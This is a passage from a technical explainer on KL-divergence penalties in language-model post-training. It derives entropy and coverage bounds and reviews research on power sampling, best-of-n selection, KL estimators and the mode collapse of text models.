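
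The pair of distributions that attains the minimum has two levels. Each distribution gives one outcome a probability of its own and spreads the remainder evenly over the other $d-1$ outcomes. The exact minimum requires a numerical search over the two probabilities, but Reeb and Wolf also prove simpler bounds. With $\Delta = H(\pi) - H(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is negative when the policy has lost entropy,

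$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \frac{\Delta^2}{3\log^2 d}$$

A sharper version is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge N\left(e^{\Delta/N} - 1 - \frac{\Delta}{N}\right), \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{4}\log^2(d-1) + 1$$

The sharper version is about six times higher when $d$ is large and the loss is small. It also agrees with the small-loss approximation, because the surprisal of a distribution over $d$ outcomes has variance at most $N$.

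The reference with one common answer and $10^{12}$ rare ones has this two-level shape. For an entropy loss of 1 nat, the sharper bound on the KL is 0.0026 nats, which matches the table to two significant figures, so the example is close to the worst possible case for its number of answers.

A 100-token text response from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has $d = 50{,}000^{100}$ possible values, so $\log d$ is 1,082 nats. By the simple bound, a policy that loses 50 nats of entropy must have a KL of at least 0.0007 nats. The sharper bound raises this minimum to 0.0043 nats and can hardly be improved. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 47.7 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over every other string. A policy that raises that probability to 52.3 per cent and keeps the rest even loses 50 nats of entropy with a KL of 0.0043 nats.

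No working language model is like that, because such a model would produce random tokens about half the time. A real reference gives random strings almost no probability, so its surprisal varies much less and the same loss of entropy requires a larger KL. How much larger depends on the reference, so a small KL alone doesn't guarantee that little entropy was lost.

Any bound must depend on $d$, because if the loss stays fixed while $d$ grows, the KL of the two-level pair falls roughly as $2\Delta^2/\log^2 d$, which tends to zero. No fixed multiple of the KL bounds the lost entropy, as the previous examples showed. Reeb and Wolf show the stronger result that no loss of entropy, however large, guarantees a positive minimum KL that holds for every reference.

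A more familiar way to relate KL to entropy uses the total variation distance $T$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality states that KL is at least $2T^2$. The Fannes–Audenaert inequality limits the change in entropy to $T\log(d-1) + h(T)$, where $h$ is the entropy of a two-way outcome, as before. Together they give a weaker lower bound on KL. When $T$ is small, $h(T)$ is much larger than $T$, so a very small movement of probability could produce a given small loss of entropy, and the combined bound shrinks faster than the square of the loss. The bound is also the same for gains and losses of entropy, although the true minimum KL differs between them.

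For an entropy loss of 1 nat with $10^{12}$ rare answers, the combined bound is 0.0019 nats instead of 0.0026. For a loss of 50 nats over 100 tokens, it is 0.0042 instead of 0.0043, so the choice of bound makes little difference there.

### How a power distribution differs from a low token temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\gamma$ also raises next-token probabilities to the power $\gamma$, but it renormalises them at every token, whereas a power distribution renormalises once, over complete responses. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the resulting distributions differ.

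*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and responses of length two. The model starts with *a* 60 per cent of the time. The second token is *a* 90 per cent of the time after an *a*, and a fair coin toss after a *b*. The responses *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* therefore have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. Sampling at a temperature of one half starts with *b* 31 per cent of the time, because this depends only on the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. The power distribution with an exponent of 2 starts with *b* 21 per cent of the time, because the uncertain second token makes each response that starts with *b* unlikely.

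*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for this. Relative to temperature, the power distribution multiplies the odds of one next token against a second by $e^{(\gamma-1)D}$, where $D$ is the Rényi entropy of the second token's continuations minus that of the first's. In the example, $D$ is 0.49 and the factor is 1.64, which raises the odds of starting with *a* from 2.25 to 3.69.

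Lowering the temperature does not generally produce the power distribution, so it does not achieve the minimum reverse KL for a given loss of entropy, though it can come close. In the two-token example, a temperature of one half lowers the entropy from 1.15 to 0.88 nats and has a reverse KL of 0.064. The power distribution with the same entropy has an exponent of about 1.6 and a reverse KL of 0.061.

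### Experiments that aim at the power distribution

Researchers have tried to sample from power distributions, or train models to match them, mainly to improve reasoning. Their results give some idea of how the policy with the least KL for a given loss of entropy behaves in practice. That KL may still be large, up to $\log(1/p_{\max})$.

Direct sampling is infeasible because computing $Z_\gamma$ requires summing over every possible response. Karan and Du instead sample approximately, using Metropolis–Hastings. They extend the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, they repeatedly pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and accept or reject the new version. The acceptance rule favours versions that are more likely under the original model, and a higher $\gamma$ strengthens this preference. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

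With an exponent of 4, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, rose from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Accuracy was 69.0 per cent with a token temperature of one quarter and 78.5 per cent with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

These gains did not seem to reduce diversity, which is usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling beat the GRPO model at every $k$ above 1, and at large $k$ it converged to the original model's score. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a faster approximation, which beat the original model at up to 4 samples and performed about the same from 8 upwards. Exponents of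 4 or 5 worked best, and 8 was too high.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many candidates in parallel, periodically dropping those with low weights and copying those with high weights. With an exponent of 4, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.8 to 71.5 per cent and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. Its pass@k matched that of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

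*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examines these samplers at realistic computing budgets and casts doubt on whether they reach the power distribution. As the exponent rose, the Metropolis–Hastings chains stopped exploring, and nearly all the changes they accepted raised the likelihood. In a parallel run with 64 candidates, the final responses had only six distinct beginnings among them, and their likelihoods hardly depended on the exponent. The good pass@k scores are therefore weak evidence that the power distribution itself keeps its diversity.

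Talwar and colleagues then trained models towards the power distribution directly. Their method relies on a result that Tomihari and Sato also derive. If the reward is a response's log-probability under the reference, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is a power distribution with exponent $\gamma = 1 + 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. For example, $\beta = 1/3$ gives $\gamma = 4$. Raters' preference for typical text can push a policy in the same direction.

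The directly trained models lost diversity. On MATH500, the pass@k of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell as the exponent increased, although single-response accuracy rose from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent at an exponent of 4. However, an exponent of 1.5 gave a better pass@k at large $k$ than no sharpening. Huang and colleagues found that incorrect responses often account for much of a model's entropy, so mild sharpening may mostly remove errors.

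Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed differently, by producing responses too short to be useful. Every additional token lowers a response's total probability, so a power distribution favours short responses. If a one-line reply has a surprisal of 10 nats and a full solution has 60, an exponent of 4 multiplies the odds in favour of the one-line reply by $e^{150}$. The instruction-tuned model did not collapse like this, perhaps because its earlier training had made responses of a suitable length more likely. The approximate samplers avoided the problem because they never reached their target.

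Distillation has produced better diversity figures, again with less sharpening than intended. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a model generate 16 candidates per prompt, weighted them with a frozen copy's power distribution at an exponent of 4, and trained the model on the weighted candidates. On samples of 200 problems from each benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as follows at a temperature of 1:

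| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best of 4 before | Best of 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.3% | 73.3% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 59.3% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 95.5% |

A fitted exponent relating a model's next-token probabilities before and after training measures how far training sharpened the model. For a smaller model with a larger teacher, the exponent was 2.02 on the model's own responses, about half the target. An additional loss term that kept next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's lowered it to between 1.19 and 1.28 at the stronger settings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly gained from a lower temperature, so it was probably sharp already. For this model, removing the term lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 4.75 points and best of 4 (pass@k with $k = 4$) by 5.5 points.

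A policy can also lose much of its variety and still have a good pass@k, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct responses. A policy with one correct solution can score the same as a policy with a thousand. Yang and colleagues tested voting among several responses, which needs broader variety. They drew eight responses per problem from the original model and compared equal votes with votes weighted for an exponent of 4. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-level mathematics.

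In a representative setting, weighting raised the average total probability of correct responses from 0.433 to 0.464. But the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072, because that wrong answer gained more probability.

Whether sharpening improves accuracy depends on which responses the reference finds likely. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show that if $P$ is the probability of a correct response under $\pi_\gamma$, then

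$$\frac{dP}{d\gamma} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct responses under the reference minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under $\pi_\gamma$. A higher exponent helps when $\delta$ is positive and does harm when it is negative. On 20 problems from MATH500, Xiao and colleagues tried exponents from 1 to 16 with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. One problem did best at 16, while another was already always correct at 2. Among single exponents applied to every problem, 2 came closest to the best choice for each, with an average shortfall of 13 percentage points, against 17 for the usual exponent of 4.

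## What a KL budget guarantees about coverage

The entropy floors derived above limit how concentrated a policy can become, but they do not identify which outputs it keeps. A developer may care more about coverage, such as whether a joke-writing model still tells any jokes that aren't puns. A budget of $K$ nats guarantees that a kind of output survives only if it makes up more than $1-e^{-K}$ of the reference's probability, a threshold of 63 per cent at 1 nat and over 99 per cent at 5. The budget more usefully limits how often the policy can produce outputs that are very rare under the reference.

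### Which outputs a policy can drop

Let $A$ be any set of responses, such as all the jokes that aren't puns. Suppose someone reads every response and records only whether it belongs to $A$. These yes-or-no records contain less information than the responses, so they can't make the policy easier to tell apart from the reference. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this idea: grouping outcomes together never increases the KL divergence. With $a = \pi(A)$ and $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$, it gives

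$$a\log\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; K$$

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this reduction to a single event to prove lower bounds on statistical error. The left-hand side is Dymetman's formula for the minimum KL needed to reach a given share of correct answers, so no better bound is possible from $K$ and $q$ alone.

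If the policy never produces $A$, the left-hand side is $\log(1/(1-q))$, so a policy can drop $A$ entirely once $K$ reaches that value. Van Erven and Harremoës give the same limit in terms of the policy's support, the set of responses it can produce. The Rényi divergence of order 0 is minus the logarithm of the support's reference probability. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, and KL is the case of order 1, so the support must have a reference probability of at least $e^{-K}$.

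| KL budget $K$ (nats) | A set must survive if its reference probability exceeds | Least reference probability of the support | Lowest policy probability of a set with reference probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 74% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 31% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045% | 0 |

Even if a set's probability must stay above zero, it can fall a great deal. With $q = 0.9$ and $K = 1$, the two terms on the left are −0.33 and 1.33 at $a = 0.31$. They sum to the full budget of 1 nat, so an output type that made up 90 per cent of the reference's responses can fall to 31 per cent. With 2 nats it can fall to 5 per cent, and with about 2.3 nats it can disappear. At 6 nats, a policy could stop producing outputs that make up 99.75 per cent of the reference's responses.

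Language models give every response some probability, so strictly their support never shrinks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum of the penalised objective gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference does, and concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse. But a response with a probability of $10^{-12}$ will almost never be sampled, and a KL budget guarantees almost the same coverage as if that probability were zero. With a budget of 1 nat, any set of responses with a total probability of 99 per cent under the policy has a probability of at least 34.6 per cent under the reference. If the set has all of the policy's probability, the minimum is 36.8 per cent.

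Developers also usually report a KL averaged over many prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the inequality still holds if $a$, $q$ and the KL are all averages, but it then limits only the average loss. An average of 1 nat could come from 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. The policy could have collapsed onto a single response for each prompt in that tenth.

### A limit on outputs that the reference finds rare

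The same inequality limits increases in probability. The terms that involve only $a$ add up to minus the entropy of a two-way outcome, which is at least $-\log 2$. The remaining terms are $a\log(1/q)$ and a quantity that is never negative. Dropping that quantity and rearranging gives the bound that Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive:

$$\pi(A) \le \frac{K + \log 2}{\log\left(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\right)}$$

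If the reference produces some kind of text once in a million responses, a policy with a KL of 1 nat can produce it at most 12.3 per cent of the time. Solving the original inequality numerically gives a tighter bound of 9.5 per cent. A policy with the same KL could entirely drop a kind of text that makes up 63 per cent of the reference's output.

The limit becomes tighter as text becomes less likely under the reference. With a 6-nat budget, a string of gibberish with a reference probability of $10^{-100}$ can make up at most 2.9 per cent of the policy's responses. This fits one of the original reasons for the penalty, to keep the text coherent. At 10 nats, the bound is below one only for sets that the reference produces less than once in 44,000 responses, so it gives no information about more common outputs.

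### When Pinsker's inequality helps

Papers often use Pinsker's inequality to turn a KL divergence into a guarantee about probabilities. The total variation distance that it limits is also the largest change in the probability of any set, so

$$\left|\pi(A) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\right| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any set's probability to 0.224. If a set's reference probability is 50 per cent, its probability under the policy must be at least 27.6 per cent, which is close to the true minimum of 28.0 per cent. The bound is much looser for rare sets. For a set with a reference probability of 1 per cent, it allows a rise to 23 per cent, but the true maximum is 8 per cent.

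*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality is empty at 2 nats and above, because probabilities can't differ by more than one. For larger divergences, the paper recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces $\sqrt{K/2}$ with $\sqrt{1-e^{-K}}$. At 5 nats, this guarantees that any set with reference probability above 99.7 per cent keeps some probability, which is slightly worse than the exact threshold of 99.3 per cent. Early RLHF experiments used targets of 6 to 10 nats, well outside the range where Pinsker's inequality is useful.

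*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that a small forward KL guarantees diversity in a way that reverse KL can't, but the inequality holds for both directions of KL. The paper also concludes that collapse carries no penalty, because an output's own term in the reverse KL goes to zero when the policy drops it. However, the lost probability has to go to other outputs, which raises their terms. Dropping outputs with a total reference probability of 10 per cent makes the reverse KL at least 0.105 nats, so there is a penalty, though it can be small.

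### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which requires no training, shows how much coverage a policy can lose at a moderate KL. It draws $n$ responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. Researchers had long calculated its reverse KL as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound.

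They also derive the resulting distribution, assuming that no two responses have the same reward. The returned response comes from the lower half of the reward ranking only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$.

| $n$ | Reverse KL at most (nats) | Chance of a response from the lowest 50% | From the lowest 90% | From the lowest 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
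| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.62 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | $9\times10^{-302}$ | $2\times10^{-46}$ | 0.004% |

With $n = 100$ the divergence is at most 3.6 nats, but in practice the policy never returns a response from the lower half of the ranking. With $n = 1{,}000$ it stays within a 6-nat target and almost never returns a response from the bottom 99 per cent.

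A developer may be glad to lose those responses if the reward is accurate. But best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them. If a reward model always scores dry humour slightly below slapstick, and the reference produces equal amounts of each, best-of-100 removes dry humour as thoroughly as it would remove nonsense.

The true KL can be far below the formula's value when a few responses are very likely. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely answers, one with a higher reward. At $n = 10$ the formula gives 1.40 nats but the true KL is 0.69, and it never exceeds log 2 however large $n$ becomes. The formula is accurate when every response is unlikely. If no response has a probability above $10^{-8}$, their bound on the error at $n = 100$ is 0.0002 nats.

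The same paper states that a small KL from the reference is desirable because it implies that the reference's capabilities are largely preserved. By the event-wise bound, this is true of abilities that appear in nearly every response, such as writing grammatically. If 99.9 per cent of the reference's responses are grammatical, a policy with a KL of 1 nat must still write grammatically at least 78 per cent of the time. But a policy can completely lose an ability that appears in 1 per cent of the reference's responses with a KL of only 0.01 nats.

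### What forward KL guarantees

A finite forward KL rules out the complete loss of any output that the reference can produce. Applying the data-processing inequality in this direction gives a minimum for every set. If the forward KL is at most $F$ and $A$ has a reference probability of $q$, then

$$\pi(A) \ge \exp\left(-\frac{F + h(q)}{q}\right)$$

where $h(q)$ is again the entropy of a two-way outcome. The minimum is never zero, but it can be tiny. With $F = 1$, a kind of output that makes up 10 per cent of the reference's responses could fall to about 1 in 570,000.

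A nearly collapsed policy can have a modest forward KL. Suppose a policy returns one fixed response 99 per cent of the time and otherwise samples from the reference. It gives every response at least a hundredth of its reference probability, so the forward KL is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, for any reference and any fixed response. If the reference is the one with one common answer and $10^{12}$ rare ones, and the fixed response is the common answer, the forward KL is 1.96 nats. The policy's entropy is then 0.17 nats, compared with 14.5 for the reference.

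Forward KL can also be large when the policy misses little of what the reference produces. If a policy closely matches the reference but never produces a set of responses that has 0.1 per cent of the reference's probability, its forward KL is infinite, even though it covers the other 99.9 per cent.

### The coverage profile

An average can be large because of a few extreme values or because of many moderate ones, so neither direction of KL measures coverage directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead count how many log-ratios exceed a threshold. They introduced this measure to compare a pretrained model with the distribution of its training data. With the reference as the target, their coverage profile is

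$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile at $N$ is the share of the reference's responses that have become at least $N$ times less likely under the policy, so a high value means poor coverage. In the ginger cat example, "Rusty" became about 3 times less likely, and "Pumpkin" and "Simba" 12.5 times. The profile is therefore 50 per cent at $N = 2$, 25 per cent at $N = 10$ and zero at $N = 100$. For the policy that returns the common answer 99 per cent of the time and otherwise samples from the reference, the profile is 50 per cent at every $N$ from 2 to 100 and zero above 100.

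A response that has become rarer by the threshold factor $N$ takes about $N$ times as many attempts to find. Chen and colleagues prove that for any $N$ there is some task, with each response marked right or wrong, on which the policy's success rate with $N$ attempts is lower than the reference's with one attempt by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. They also prove that, conversely, if the profile is low at $N$, the policy can nearly match the reference on every task with somewhat more than $N$ attempts.

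Forward KL limits the profile through the inequality

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)}{\log N - 1 + 1/N}$$

With a forward KL of 1 nat, at most 28 per cent of the reference's responses can have become 100 times rarer, compared with up to 65 per cent for a reverse KL of 1 nat. The difference grows with the divergence and the rarity threshold. At 5 nats, at most 39 per cent of responses can have become a million times rarer under forward KL, compared with 99.3 per cent under reverse KL.

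Chen and colleagues show that the forward bound is nearly the best possible in the worst case, but their experiments suggest that it is often pessimistic. They trained transformers to find paths through layered graphs and compared each model with the known distribution of correct paths. The forward KL after training grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile did not change. In another run, the KL fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ the coverage profile predicted success within $N$ attempts better than the KL did. The tasks were synthetic, and the models were compared with training data rather than with a reference model.

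### Estimating KL from the policy's own samples

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the usual estimate of reverse KL, which averages the log-ratio of policy to reference probability over the policy's own samples, is unbiased but noisy and can be negative. Their alternative computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and sums the results. It is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the usual estimate.

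Estimating reverse KL more precisely still doesn't show which responses the policy has stopped giving. Under the reference with one common answer and $10^{12}$ rare ones, a policy that always gives the common answer has the same reverse KL as one that never gives it. The per-sample probability ratios in their training logs would also match, because every sampled response has twice its reference probability under either policy.

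A popular estimator can also hide part of the divergence. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), developers often prefer an estimator called K3 because its variance is lower. It adds a correction to each log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

The correction averages to zero only if the policy can produce everything the reference can, a condition that Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the policy always gives the common answer, each sample contributes 0.69 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.19 nats, and the estimate is half a nat too low. If the policy gives the rare answers a total probability of $10^{-9}$, K3 is correct on average, but only because one sample in a billion contributes about 500 million nats. A developer who draws a million samples has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing none of these and getting an estimate of 0.19 nats.

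The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ in that correction does contain some information about lost outputs. Its average over the policy's samples equals the reference probability of the policy's support. Xu (2026) proves this in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* for neural samplers, which are models trained to draw from a distribution with a known formula, usually in physics. In the example the average is 0.5, so we can tell that half of the reference's probability is missing, but not which half. The average no longer shows the loss if the policy still produces the lost outputs occasionally. When the rare answers keep a total probability of 1 per cent, the ratio is about 0.5 for most samples and 50 for one in a hundred, so the average returns to 1.

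Research on neural samplers shows the same blind spot in practice. A standard check, the effective sample size, measures how even these ratios are across the model's samples, with 1 as the best score. Xu shows that a sampler that reproduces part of the target perfectly and omits the rest scores exactly 1. Samplers trained with reverse KL that found only two of a target's eight clusters scored between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 per cent of the target's probability. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024) and *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) both recommend measures averaged over samples from the target instead. In physics, such samples can be very hard to obtain.

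Samples from the target are easy to get for language models, because the target is the reference model. A developer who has the reference can draw responses from it, compute their probabilities under both the reference and the policy, and estimate the forward KL and the coverage profile directly. Reweighting the policy's samples to imitate the reference's is a poor substitute. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general settings such reweighting takes about $e^F$ samples, where $F$ is the forward KL, or about 485 million at 20 nats.

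A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference has a 90 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that the reference shows once in 10,000 responses. The coverage profile also compares exact strings, so a policy that tells the same jokes in new words can appear to have lost most of them. To find out whether the policy still tells a certain kind of joke, a developer has to sort samples from both models by kind and compare the counts.

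## How the cost is spread over a sequence, and what measurements of real models show

A language model's divergence from the reference adds up token by token. Fixing a single early choice can remove most of the variety from a long response while adding only a few nats, whereas fixing the wording of every sentence usually adds far more. Measurements of real models suggest that post-training often makes its largest changes at a small share of tokens, many of them near the start of the response. Few studies report both the KL of whole responses and the variety of kinds of response, so there is little direct evidence of how much variety a model loses per nat.

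### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio between policy and reference is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

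Here $y_{<t}$ is the opening, meaning the text before position $t$. For each position, the formula compares the two models' next-token distributions after each opening that the policy writes, then averages the results. Divergence after an opening that the policy never writes contributes nothing, however large.

Suppose the reference always gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.5, and training makes the policy output that token every time. Each position contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a 200-token response has a reverse KL of 139 nats. This is far above the early RLHF targets of 6 to 10 nats.

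Suppose the prompt asks for a speech. One time in a hundred, the reference starts with the first word of a famous speech and continues with the rest of the memorized text, 1,000 tokens in all. Otherwise it generates a new speech, with an average entropy of 1 nat per token. A policy that always starts the famous speech has a reverse KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, all of it at the first token. Its entropy is almost zero, compared with about 990 nats for the reference.

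After the first word, this policy's next-token probabilities match the reference's in every context. It lost its variety because it now reaches only contexts where the reference was already certain. An early choice of plan, persona or format can determine much of a response in the same way, though rarely as completely.

If the reference gave each later token of the recitation a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, the policy could keep the reference's distribution over those tokens without adding to the KL. Forcing all of them to their most likely values would add 10 nats.

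| Change to the policy | Length (tokens) | Reverse KL (nats) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token forced, reference probability 0.5 | 200 | 139 | 0.69 |
| One early choice, reference probability 0.01 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.0046 |
| The same choice, then every token forced at 0.99 | 1,000 | 14.6 | 0.0146 |

Training logs often give the KL as an average per token, which means little without the response length. The 6-nat target of Ziegler and colleagues applied to 24-token continuations, which is 0.25 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same total is 0.006 nats per token. An average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. By the $\log(1/p)$ formula, that is enough for a policy to always return one fixed response with a reference probability of $2\times10^{-22}$.

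### Strings and kinds

Most people who ask for variety want different kinds of response, such as stories on different themes, rather than different strings. If each response belongs to exactly one kind, the entropy of the strings splits as it did for correct and incorrect responses:

$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{kind}) + H(\text{string}\mid\text{kind})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the wording within a kind. The reverse KL is likewise the sum of the KL between the two models' distributions over kinds and the average KL within a kind.

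In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for a short story, and the reference model's stories have ten possible themes. The most likely theme has probability 0.3, and the other nine share the rest equally. The entropy over themes is 2.15 nats, equivalent to 8.6 equally likely themes. The wording within each theme has an entropy of 300 nats.

A policy that always picks the favourite theme, and otherwise writes as before, has a reverse KL of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. Its entropy over themes is zero, but its entropy over strings falls by only 0.7 per cent, from 302 nats to 300, so a developer who monitors string entropy would hardly notice the change. String entropy could even rise if the favourite theme allowed more varied wording than the others.

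In the opposite kind of collapse, a second policy keeps all ten themes in their original proportions but tells only one fixed story for each. If each story has a surprisal of 60 nats within its theme, the reverse KL is 60 nats, fifty times as high as for the policy with one theme. Yet ten stories from this policy would cover about six different themes on average, compared with one from the other policy. In this example, a limit on the KL preserves variety in wording much better than variety in themes, because the reference gives a single wording a far lower probability than a theme.

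The result depends on how one defines a kind. A policy that keeps all ten themes might still give every hero the same name. Averaging the KL over prompts would show even less of the loss of variety. If one prompt in twenty asks for a story and the policy is unchanged on the rest, collapse onto the favourite theme adds only 0.06 nats to the average KL.

### How probable the likeliest response is

The reverse KL from collapsing onto one exact response depends on how likely that response is under the reference model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, uses a biased coin to explain why the most likely text is almost never sampled. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of tosses is all heads, but a long run of tosses almost never comes out that way. For 1,000 tosses, a policy that always returned all heads would have a reverse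 KL of 105 nats and lose 325 nats of entropy.

Machine translation researchers were the first to measure this for neural text models, because translation systems usually search for the most probable output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found this output exactly. Adding a token never raises a translation's probability, so their search could abandon a partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one found so far. They tested an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences, and for 51.8 per cent of them the most probable translation was an empty string.

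A model's most likely output can still be rare. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) sampled 1,000 translations per sentence, in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. Depending on the direction, the samples included at least one empty translation for between 7.2 and 29.1 per cent of held-out sentences. For those sentences, an average of only 1.2 samples per thousand were empty. Always producing an output that has probability one in a thousand under the reference model gives a reverse KL of 6.9 nats.

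These models spread their probability thinly over many translations. The distinct translations among the same 1,000 samples covered between 16.4 and 57.8 per cent of the probability on the held-out sentences. On separate test sets, they covered less than 10 per cent for German and less than 1 per cent for Nepali and Sinhala. For 37 per cent of the held-out sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different.

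Tasks with fewer acceptable outputs give a very different result. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same type of model to translate and to correct grammar. In grammar correction, the single best output had 40 per cent of the probability on average. A policy that always returned a response with that probability would have a reverse KL of 0.92 nats. In translation, even 1,000 candidates together had less than half the probability for nearly all sentences.

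In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended exact search to a general language model, LLaMA-7B. The model's most likely response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. The figure was 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

They argue that even a perfectly trained model can behave like this. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contains one of ten faulty outputs instead. Each good abstract then has so little probability that a faulty output is the likeliest if faults occur more than about 8 times in $10^{30}$. This fits their results, in which the likeliest response tended to be empty for open-ended prompts but not for factual questions with one answer.

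Yoshida and colleagues also give the log-probabilities of translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty string had a log-probability of −7.91, and the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60. A policy that always returned that sentence would have a reverse KL of 9.6 nats, slightly below a 10-nat target.

These measurements cover translation systems and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the exact probabilities may not carry over to current models. The reason for the pattern should still apply, because it depends on the number of acceptable responses. For long, open-ended responses, collapse onto one good wording is likely to produce a KL of many nats. Collapse onto one kind of response is more likely to go unnoticed because the KL can stay small.

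### The branching factor of base and aligned models

Exact search is impractical for long responses, but average entropy is easier to estimate. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report it as a branching factor,

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the response and $N$ its length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Entropy obeys a chain rule like that of KL, so one can estimate $H$ by sampling responses and adding up the next-token entropies along each.

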